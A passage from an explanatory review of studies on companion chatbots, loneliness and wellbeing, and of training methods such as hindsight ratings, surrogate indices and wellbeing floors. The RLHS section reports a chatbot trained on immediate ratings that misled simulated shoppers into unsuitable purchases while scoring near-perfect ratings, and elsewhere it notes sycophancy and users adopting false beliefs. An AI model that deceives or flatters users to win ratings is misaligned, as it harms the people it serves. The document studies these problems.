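The strongest reason to doubt that argument is that the trial controlled how long people talked. Everyone's conversations were equally short, totaling roughly two or three hours over the month. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the harm may come from heavy use crowding out healthier activities. If people talk longer to a chatbot that seeks a relationship, just as people ate more of Hall's ultra-processed meals, the trial would have missed that harm. It would also have missed any benefit that comes only from longer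 conversations, or from being able to talk to the chatbot at a difficult moment instead of a scheduled time.

The average could also hide serious harm to a few people. No participant used the trial's "Report Harm" button to report a serious problem, but a harm that affects one person in 2,000 might not have occurred in the trial.

### Emotional conversations and political ones

Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.17). The researchers assigned topics at random, so the topic probably caused the difference, but the comparison can't show whether emotional conversations worsened emotional health or political ones improved it.

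Kirk and colleagues compared people who discussed emotional topics or politics with the chatbot for a month with people who had a single session. The emotional-topics group had about the same emotional health as the single-session group, while the politics group had better emotional health. This may mean that emotional conversations did no direct harm, but people missed out on the benefit of spending the time on something else.

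The size of that benefit is unclear. One version of the paper gives 0.16 standard deviations and another gives 0.09, both with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. An estimate like this should be near the middle of its interval, but 0.09 is almost at the bottom. The researchers may have changed the estimate to 0.09 without updating the interval. If so, the correct interval is probably lower and could come close to zero.

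The cause of the difference is also less certain than the difference itself, because the comparison with the single-session group was not randomized. It would be surprising if arguing with a chatbot about government policy improved people's emotional health. Participants may have enjoyed learning about the issues, or those who signed up for the month-long study may already have been more likely to improve.

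Either way, using a chatbot for emotional support did not improve people's emotional health over the month. That may not apply to chatbots designed for therapy or to newer models. The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, which was much smaller than the best commercial models even at the time.

### Lonely people and frequent users

A third of the participants in the month-long study had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4% did so every day. At the end of the trial, participants who had used AI heavily beforehand scored about 20 points higher (out of 100) on intention to seek AI companionship than those who had rarely or never used AI. The heavy users also reported more reliance and separation distress.

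In another case of wanting without liking, people who started with poorer social health found the chatbots slightly less engaging but were slightly more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

Kirk and colleagues ran 104 tests of whether the combination of a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics affected some groups of people differently from others. None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Lonely people wanted AI companionship more than others did, but the trial found no evidence that a relationship-seeking chatbot increased this desire more in them. Such differences are hard to detect, so even a trial with 2,000 people could easily have missed some.

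### Later trials

Google DeepMind has since tested memory more closely. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations for one group, had information from a survey each person had filled in for another, and had neither for a third. Repeated conversations affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalization did. This fits the UK trial, in which memory made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend but had no effect on most other measures. In the DeepMind study, however, personalization did affect what people disclosed and how they responded to advice.

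Attachment that grows with repetition may not be specific to chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The UK trial had no group that did a daily activity without AI, so it can't show how much of the growth in separation distress came from having a pleasant routine. But the routine can't explain the differences between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots, because it was the same for both.

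The UK trial also had no group that was asked to avoid AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial of 1,400 Americans that compared sycophantic, challenging and neutral chatbots over 12 sessions and included a group without AI. The finding in its title is relevant to the UK trial because the steering vector used there raised sycophancy along with relationship-seeking.

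Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also saw other people more in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. As in the UK trial, there was no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing.

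The result needs some caution because participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, against 14% of the two-week group. But it could help reconcile the UK trial's null result with the worry that AI replaces contact with other people. Most of Zhao and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, not for company. Loneliness may therefore depend more on how often people turn to a chatbot instead of a person than on how friendly the chatbot is. Kirk and colleagues may have found no effect because they kept the amount of conversation much the same for everyone.

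## What trials and long-term surveys of companion chatbots found

The UK trial compared versions of one chatbot. Other studies compare using a chatbot with talking to a person or doing something else, or follow users for up to a year. People tend to feel less lonely straight after talking to a companion chatbot. Over several weeks, their loneliness has mostly not fallen, though a chatbot designed for therapy did reduce symptoms of depression. People who use chatbots mainly for company report worse wellbeing than other users, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference the chatbots caused.

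### Relief within a session

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) tested a claim by Replika's chief executive and investors that lonely people were using the app and that it helped them. The researchers measured loneliness before and after people talked to a companion chatbot, talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. People also underestimated how much the chatbot would help them. Those who have never tried a companion chatbot may therefore undervalue it, whereas the usual worry is that people like these chatbots more than they benefit from them.

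In a second experiment, participants used a companion for seven days and kept getting relief from it. The researchers had thought the benefit might fade as people found the chatbot more predictable, but it didn't.

To find out why loneliness fell, the researchers compared a full companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simple chatbot that could do only a few tasks. Loneliness fell more when people felt heard, meaning they thought the chatbot had received what they said with attention, empathy and respect. Feeling heard explained more of the improvement than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation.

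This is some of the best evidence that warmth itself does people good, at least for a while. But the researchers could randomize only the chatbot, not how heard people felt, so someone whose mood improved for another reason might also have felt more heard by it.

Asking people how lonely they are before and after a conversation may also encourage them to report an improvement. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked only afterwards and still found a benefit. But participants knew what they had just done, so their expectations could still have influenced their answers. Schoenberger, writing in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, quotes a marketing professor who praises the study for showing "momentary relief from loneliness", which is a good description of the result.

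### Two weeks with a chatbot or a stranger

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) tested whether that relief accumulates. Li's team at the University of British Columbia recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many people have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. For two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

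The team designed Sam to be warm. Drawing on research into relationships, they instructed it to listen actively, validate emotions and express care without judging. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that both texting groups exchanged an average of eight to ten messages a day.

404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted a person. Those who texted the chatbot Sam ended up as lonely as those who kept a journal. This surprised the researchers, who had thought AI might help as much as a random student, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

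The researchers analysed the messages and found that Sam had shown more empathy and engagement than the human partners, so a lack of warmth does not explain its failure. Students felt less negative straight after texting either Sam or a human partner, and a company that asked for feedback at that point would have seen little wrong with Sam. It would have needed to measure loneliness two weeks later to find the difference.

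The researchers suspect that people need to give care as well as receive it. Students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Unlike Sam, a fellow student can also invite someone to a study group. A third of the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end, while very few students kept talking to Sam. At least in this group, a very supportive chatbot didn't reduce loneliness and wasn't hard to give up.

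The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the human partners met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, so there was limited room for improvement. With about 100 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so the researchers could have missed a smaller benefit from Sam.

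In a larger UK trial of advice rather than companionship, Luettgau and colleagues (2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*) had 2,302 people talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either their hobbies or their health, career or relationships. Three-quarters of those who received advice later said they had followed it. Two to three weeks after the conversation, however, the advice group's wellbeing was no better than the hobby group's. Following advice is a stronger sign of approval than clicking a thumbs-up, but it did not indicate a lasting benefit in this trial.

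### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analysed results from 981 of them. Each of the nine groups combined one mode (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with one kind of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever participants liked).

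The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Neither the mode nor the kind of conversation made a significant difference to any of these. With about 330 people in each mode, the trial would probably have detected a difference of a little over 0.2 standard deviations, but it could have missed a smaller one.

The researchers set only a five-minute minimum, and people who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on these measures. The extra use may have made them lonelier, or they may have used it more because they were already lonely.

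An early summary of the trial reported that voice was associated with better wellbeing once the analysis accounted for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment is risky because the mode may itself affect how long people talk. If an expressive voice makes ordinary users stay longer, the kinds of people who talk for twenty minutes a day will differ between the voice and text groups, so comparing them won't be a fair test.

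The researchers analysed only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, because many had missed surveys, skipped daily conversations or used the chatbot too little. The results therefore describe people willing to talk to ChatGPT almost every day for a month, and probably exclude anyone who hated it.

### A shift in whom people want to talk to

The same trial did find one effect of the kind of conversation. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked at whether participants would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, a human, both or neither.

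| Conversations during the month | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Talking to ChatGPT about personal matters made people more inclined to do so again and less inclined to turn to a person. People who discussed whatever they liked, which is closest to normal use, also became more inclined to turn to AI. Their shift away from people was smaller and could have been due to chance. In the UK trial, emotional conversations also made people keener on AI companionship.

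However, nearly a third of the personal group already favoured AI at the start, compared with a fifth of the impersonal group. With about 330 people per group, chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to drop out when they had to do it daily. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, which helps, but dropout could still have exaggerated the shift.

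People were also more likely to choose AI at the end if ChatGPT had validated their feelings more and shown them more affection and empathy. Those shown more empathy were less likely to choose a human. These behaviours are close to what this literature means by warmth, but the researchers did not vary them. ChatGPT shows more empathy to people who bring it problems, and such people may have been moving towards AI anyway.

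The trial measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. It also can't show whether using ChatGPT affected loneliness, because every group used it. The 21-day trial is more informative on that point because it compared an AI companion with word games. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that chatting had no significant overall effect on people's social health, loneliness or relationships. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends.

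### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

OpenAI also studied ordinary users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used a language model to search more than 3 million conversations for 25 signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. No person read the conversations. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, where people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected it to encourage emotional use.

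Researchers compared randomly chosen ChatGPT voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day. They followed about 6,000 heavy users for three months. Signs of emotional involvement were generally more common among the power users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs. Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way.

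Differences were smaller in a survey of 4,076 people. Power users were slightly more likely than other respondents to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The survey was an optional pop-up on the website, so respondents may not be typical.

Across the conversation analysis and the month-long trial, Phang and colleagues found that people in roughly the top tenth for use showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less contact with others. Their very heavy use looks like success on an engagement metric, but a company that treated it as a possible warning could use the same data to find users who may need help.

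A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found no proof that people form true attachments to AI companions or become addicted to them. Clinical addiction involves losing control over a behaviour and continuing it despite serious harm. Signs of dependence, such as questionnaire answers about missing a chatbot or the number of hours spent with it, can't establish either.

### How lonely users can make a chatbot look harmful

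Most evidence on long-term use comes from people who chose whether to use a chatbot and how much. This self-selection can make the evidence misleading.

Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely. Half of the lonely people start using a companion chatbot, as do a tenth of the other 800. The chatbot has 180 users, of whom 100 are lonely (56%). Among the 820 people who don't use it, 100 are lonely (12%). A survey would find that users are more than four times as likely to be lonely, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness.

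Now suppose the chatbot helps, and one in five of its lonely users stops being lonely. That leaves 80 lonely users out of 180, or 44%, so the chatbot would still look harmful in a survey. A trial that gave the chatbot to a random half of the town would show that it helps. Each half would start with 100 lonely people, and that number would fall to 80 in the half with the chatbot.

| What researchers do | Lonely with the chatbot | Lonely without it |
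|---|---|---|
| Survey the town, chatbot has no effect | 56% | 12% |
| Survey the town, chatbot helps one lonely user in five | 44% | 12% |
| Assign the chatbot at random, same benefit | 16% | 20% |

Surveying the same people repeatedly is better than surveying them once, because researchers can compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. People who have always been shy and lonely then don't distort the result, but events between surveys still can. For example, someone whose relationship ends in March might be using a chatbot most evenings by May, and be lonelier still by September because they have lost touch with friends they shared with their partner. The surveys would show rising use followed by rising loneliness, though the break-up caused both.

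Random assignment rules this out only for what the researchers assign. The MIT and OpenAI trial randomly assigned the mode and topic, so its comparisons between modes are much more reliable than its comparison between heavy and light users. To learn what heavy use does, researchers have to randomize the amount of use. The trial that paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI came closest to this, and it found a small drop in loneliness.

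### Companionship on Character.AI

The largest close study of companion users is a single survey, so self-selection affects all its results. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Of these, 237 also shared conversations totaling 464,687 messages.

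Only 12% of users said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". A company that asked users why they used the app would therefore miss much of the companionship on its platform.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, and those who named it reported lower wellbeing than other users. The researchers also found lower wellbeing when they identified companionship use from people's descriptions or conversations. But more intense use in general was associated with higher wellbeing.

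The study's best-known finding is that the link between companionship and lower wellbeing was stronger among people who used chatbots more intensely or disclosed more about themselves. The paper's regression results show quite different patterns for intensity and disclosure. In this table, 0 is the wellbeing of a person with average intensity or disclosure whose main use of chatbots is not companionship. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

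| | Low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By intensity of use** | | | |
| Other main purpose | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Companionship | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| **By self-disclosure** | | | |
| Other main purpose | −0.08 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Companionship | +0.02 | −0.28 | −0.58 |

Among companionship users, wellbeing was about the same however intensely they used chatbots. Among other users, heavier use went with better wellbeing, so the gap between the two groups grew with use. These figures therefore aren't evidence that a person seeking company would feel better by using the app less. But companionship users who disclosed more about themselves reported lower wellbeing.

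People may disclose more because they are already struggling, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Of the conversations with high self-disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts.

Both patterns are also fragile. They are based on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main purpose, and neither was statistically significant when the researchers instead identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots.

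Chatbot companionship did not seem to make up for having few friends. The gap in wellbeing between people with small and large social networks was about the same whether or not they used chatbots mainly for company. Having a large network was less strongly linked to wellbeing among intense users, and the researchers suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of friendship. But the same result also means that intense use was more strongly linked to higher wellbeing among people with small networks, perhaps because they got more out of it.

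An article from Stanford (2026) says that Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack" and adds that it may be "downright junk food". In this view, a chatbot gives lonely people quick relief but not what they need for lasting wellbeing, and may leave them lonelier and with less human contact. Zhao says in the article that companies design AI companions to promote engagement.

"Snack" fits the trials fairly well. De Freitas and colleagues found relief after a session, and Li's students felt better after texting Sam but were no less lonely at the end of the trial. "Junk food" is a stronger claim, because it implies that the product harms people over time. Researchers controlled what people ate to establish that ultra-processed food makes them eat more, and the Character.AI survey had no comparable control.

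### A year of repeated surveys

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* is a longer study by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who both worked on the student trial. They surveyed adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. According to PsyPost, 2,149 people took part, and between 26% and 30% used chatbots socially.

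Whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict a significant change, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

These results are consistent with a vicious circle in which loneliness leads to chatbot use and chatbot use to more loneliness, but the evidence for each half comes from a different measure. A single question is a noisy measure of loneliness, though it may pick up short-term changes that a more stable scale misses. The surveys were also four months apart, so the study can't separate the effects of chatbots from those of a break-up or a move in between.

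Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and caution against strong conclusions, but some coverage has been less careful. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, presents the study under the heading "Lonelier with chatbots", which describes only one of the two measures.

### Evidence of lasting benefit

The clearest lasting benefit comes from a chatbot designed for treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot on 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest joined a waiting list.

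Among people with depression, scores on a standard depression questionnaire fell by about 6 points in four weeks for those using Therabot and by under 3 points for those on the waiting list. By eight weeks, the reductions were about 8 and 4 points. Anxiety symptoms and concerns about eating also improved more in the Therabot group. These effects are large for this field and lasted at least a month after the main treatment period.

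Unlike Chai's and Meta's chatbots, Therabot was fine-tuned on conversations that mental health experts had written to follow established methods of therapy, rather than on what users approved of or how long they stayed. Staff monitored the conversations for safety during the trial. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and felt a bond with it similar to the one patients report with human therapists, which shows that people can feel close to a chatbot and still get better.

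The trial doesn't show that warmth caused the improvement. Therabot also taught people skills for dealing with their symptoms, and the trial didn't test a version that taught the same skills without warmth. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people who know help is coming may put off other efforts to get better. Comparing Therabot with an ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT would show how much its special training adds. Participants also had clinical symptoms, so they had much more room to improve than Li's students.

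Some evidence favours ordinary companions too. PsyPost reports that Replika reduced loneliness in a randomised study of 120 severely lonely students, some of whom followed a structured plan for using the app. The plan may have mattered as much as the app, and most people who download a companion chatbot don't get one. But very lonely people may also have more to gain than the mildly lonely students who texted Sam.

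Warmth could even have benefits that people don't notice. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes versions of a chatbot, with different levels of empathy, that coached people to be more physically active over several weeks. The researchers suggest that participants may have benefited from the more empathetic versions without consciously noticing the differences. This is a hypothesis based on trends that were mostly not statistically significant. If it is right, a developer who relied on ratings could build a chatbot with too little warmth.

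Random assignment may also hide benefits for people who want a chatbot. Shi and colleagues tested this in two further experiments. They asked participants whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. People who had chosen AI and got it rated their conversations higher than people who talked to a stranger rated theirs. Those who had wanted a human but got AI were somewhat more satisfied than people who talked to a stranger, but mostly rated their conversations no higher.

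A language model rated the AI as equally empathetic in both cases, so the difference seems to lie in the users. Getting their choice may have pleased them, or people who already liked AI may have rated it higher. The experiments can't separate these explanations because researchers can't assign preferences at random. The experiments measured only immediate reactions, but they suggest a trial's average could understate how much a chatbot helps people who seek it out.

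### The studies side by side

The table lists the main studies roughly from the shortest to the longest. The Character.AI survey comes last because it had no follow-up.

| Study | Design | Length | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Experiments comparing a companion with a person, videos or nothing | One session; one week | Loneliness | Relief about equal to talking to a person; continued for a week |
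| Li | Random assignment to a student, a chatbot or a journal | Two weeks | Loneliness | Fell with a student; chatbot no better than a journal |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Random assignment to AI advice or casual conversation | Two to three weeks | Wellbeing | Most people followed the advice; no lasting benefit |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Random assignment to a companion or word games | Three weeks | Loneliness, social health, relationships | No significant overall effect |
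| Fang and colleagues | Random assignment to three modes and three kinds of conversation | Four weeks | Loneliness, social contact, dependence, problematic use | No significant effect of assignment; people who chose heavier use did worse |
| Shi and colleagues | Further analysis of the same trial | Four weeks | Whom people would talk to about personal issues | Personal conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from people |
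| Heinz and colleagues | Random assignment to a therapy chatbot or a waiting list | Eight weeks | Depression, anxiety, eating concerns | Larger improvements with the chatbot |
| Phang and colleagues | Analysis of conversations and a survey of users | Up to three months | Signs of emotional involvement and dependence | Concentrated in a small group of heavy users |
| *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* | Four surveys of the same people | Twelve months | Loneliness, social connection | Use predicted more loneliness on one measure but not on the other |
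| Zhang and colleagues | One survey, plus shared conversations | No follow-up | Wellbeing | Lower among people seeking companionship, especially those who disclosed more |

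## Training on delayed judgements and wellbeing constraints

The outcome studies measured loneliness and mood to evaluate existing chatbots. A developer could also use such outcomes to decide how warm to make a chatbot. Researchers have proposed collecting ratings later, predicting long-term wellbeing from early signals, setting a minimum level of wellbeing, and rewarding behaviour that psychologists link to wellbeing. So far they have tested these methods mostly on simulated users or on outcomes other than wellbeing.

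### Rating advice after seeing the result

Someone who rates a conversation as it ends has to guess how things will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. A shopping assistant that exaggerates a television's features may get a good rating because the customer expects to be pleased. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive by showing evaluators the consequences before asking for their judgement. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main experiment it worked like this:

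1. A simulated customer with a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. A language model acting as the evaluator compares two such interactions and picks the better one.
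5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give advice like that in the preferred interaction.

The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying. For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on judgements made before the outcome was known.

They also calculated how much each customer really benefited. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,500 when the cheapest suitable option was $1,000 scored 0.67. The table gives results for one small model, Llama-2-7B, with ratings also on a scale from −1 to 1.

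| Training | Average rating | Average true benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate judgements got almost perfect ratings while leading most customers to buy the wrong thing.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in each way. At the end of the conversation, average ratings were nearly equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for immediate training and 3.69 for hindsight training. Once buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the averages were 2.65 for immediate training and 3.71 for hindsight training. The researchers measured regret by letting buyers return the product, and found a rate of 64% with immediate training and 23% with hindsight training. A company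 with only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people better.

The effects of warmth would be much harder to simulate. Whether the television has 8K resolution can be looked up, but no table lists how six months of warm conversation will affect someone's loneliness. A simulator that has learned to predict that kind words cure loneliness would reward warmth, and one that has learned to predict the harms people fear from AI companions would penalize it. The chatbot couldn't manipulate these errors through what it told the user, but training would still push it toward whatever behavior they rewarded.

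The effects of warmth may also take longer to appear. A customer can check a television's resolution on the first day, but a friendship with a chatbot may take months to affect someone's other friendships. Liang and colleagues prove that a hindsight judgement gets closer to a judgement of the whole outcome as the evaluator sees more of what follows. If each week counts for 90% as much as the week before, an evaluator who sees the first four weeks misses up to 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the total weight, and one who sees half a year misses about 6%.

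### What delay alone would do to warmth

A developer could avoid simulation by asking real users for ratings after several weeks. In the UK trial, people found relationship-seeking chatbots more engaging than the others, and this gap shrank by 62% over the month but did not reverse. Delayed ratings would therefore have weakened, but not removed, the incentive to train chatbots to seek relationships.

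Training can amplify even a weakened preference. In the earlier example, 60% of people preferred the warm reply, which gave it a score advantage of 0.405, and training to the optimum made the chatbot choose it 98% of the time. If the advantage shrank by 62%, to 0.154, the chatbot would still choose the warm reply 82% of the time.

The result also depends on what the developer asks. Kirk and colleagues found that, averaged over the month, relationship-seeking changed how helpful people found the chatbot by only 0.2 points out of 100. But it made them feel 10 points more understood and 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended. A developer who waited a month and then trained on answers to "How much would you miss this chatbot?" would be rewarding attachment.

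Training on later ratings helps most when those ratings move towards what is good for people. In the invented example of fading novelty, regular users' ratings peak at a warmth of 0.3, while first ratings peak at 0.5. Tuning for the later ratings gives wellbeing of 50.75, compared with 48.75 for first ratings and a maximum of 51. Delay recovers most of the loss only because the example moves the peak that far, and it would have gained nothing if the peak had stayed at 0.5.

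Delaying the judgement also doesn't help when users never find out that a chatbot misled them, as with the Claude users who adopted false beliefs. Users who leave in disgust may not answer a later survey.

### Predicting wellbeing from early signals

Companies update their chatbots too often to wait six months for each test result. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate a long-term effect from early signals, called surrogates. The method combines a short experiment, which shows how a change affects these signals, with longer-term observational data, which show how they predict the eventual outcome. The surrogate index is the outcome that the signals predict.

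In the simplest version, the estimated effect is a sum:

effect on outcome = b₁ × effect on signal 1 + b₂ × effect on signal 2 + …

Each b measures how strongly a signal predicts the outcome in the longer-term data. If the change is a smaller school class and the outcome is graduation, the signals might be maths and reading scores. For a chatbot, they might be loneliness and time spent with friends after two weeks.

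Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of data. Employment in the first 18 months was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over all nine years. The estimate was more precise than one based on the long-term data, with standard errors 35% smaller.

The method needs three conditions:

- **Fair comparison:** the experiment assigns people to versions at random, or the researchers can adjust for the differences between groups.
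- **Surrogacy:** the early signals carry the whole effect. Among people with the same signals and background, knowing which version they used would not improve a prediction of the outcome.
- **Comparability:** the signals predict the outcome in the same way in both sets of data.

The surrogacy condition is the hardest to meet. A company can't check it with these two sets of data alone, because neither records both the version people used and how they fared in the long run. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertisements. People who click on an informative advertisement are more likely to buy the product, so clicks predict sales. But a clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so the same prediction would be wrong.

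### Why retention is a poor surrogate

Retention can fail in the same way. Suppose that among a chatbot's existing users, those who are still active after 30 days go on to score 4 points higher for wellbeing than those who left, because the people it helped were the ones who stayed. The company tests a warmer version, and retention rises from 40% to 50%. The surrogate index predicts that average wellbeing will rise by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points.

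If the extra users stayed because they had become attached to the chatbot but got no benefit from it, the true effect on wellbeing is zero. If everyone who keeps using the warmer version also stays up late because of it, and each loses one point of wellbeing as a result, average wellbeing falls by 0.5 points. The index would then rise while wellbeing fell, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

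In the UK trial, attachment grew without any detectable benefit. The trial couldn't measure retention because it paid people to return, but if attachment also brings people back, retention can rise with no gain in wellbeing.

The Character.AI survey suggests that comparability could fail too. More intense use was associated with higher wellbeing among people who used chatbots mainly for other purposes, but not among those who wanted company. An index based on the first group would overestimate wellbeing in the second.

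Hidden causes can also distort the index. For example, people with plenty of free time may use a chatbot more now and a year from now, which makes early use look more important than it is. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring such causes leads to overestimates. A company could then see engagement rise at first and retention fall later.

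Measuring more signals helps. If the company also asked about sleep and time with friends, the index would probably detect the late nights. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of surrogates that have correctly predicted long-term effects in several studies. Chatbot researchers would need more long trials to build such a library for wellbeing.

Other technology companies have had more encouraging experiences with short tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, for instance, the results after two weeks and two months led to the same launch decision 95% of the time. The participants also found that the best predictor of a long-term outcome is often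 an early measurement of the same outcome. By that reasoning, a chatbot company should ask users about their wellbeing after two weeks instead of inferring it from retention.

But these were business outcomes, and the exceptions included changes to the quality of content. One participant also warned that a surrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome once people try to raise it. Even if engagement on day 7 has always predicted engagement on day 60, a team could raise only day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days.

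Companies can use a surrogate index to choose policies as well as to evaluate them. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to choose policies that would raise a business's revenue over 18 months. These policies detectably outperformed the existing one, but policies chosen to maximize revenue over the first one to six months did not. A similar approach might work for wellbeing, but only with an index that had correctly predicted the results of long chatbot trials.

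### A floor on wellbeing

Even a developer who could measure wellbeing perfectly would have to decide how much of it to give up for higher ratings. Meta combined its scores in a weighted sum, so enough extra hearts could make up for a less helpful reply. A developer could instead set a minimum level of wellbeing and maximize ratings among the versions that meet it.

In the invented example from the start, ratings peak at a warmth of 0.5 and wellbeing at 0.2. Suppose the developer requires wellbeing of at least 50.5:

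50 + 10w − 25w² ≥ 50.5

This holds when w is between about 0.06 and 0.34. Ratings rise throughout that range, so the developer picks 0.34. The rating is then 69, only one point below its maximum, and wellbeing is 1.75 points higher than it would be without the floor. The table shows the results for other floors.

| Wellbeing floor | Chosen warmth | Rating | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 70 | 48.75 |
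| 50 | 0.4 | 69.6 | 50 |
| 50.5 | 0.34 | 69.0 | 50.5 |
| 50.75 | 0.3 | 68.4 | 50.75 |
| 51 | 0.2 | 66.4 | 51 |

The first improvements in wellbeing are cheap, but the last quarter of a point costs two rating points.

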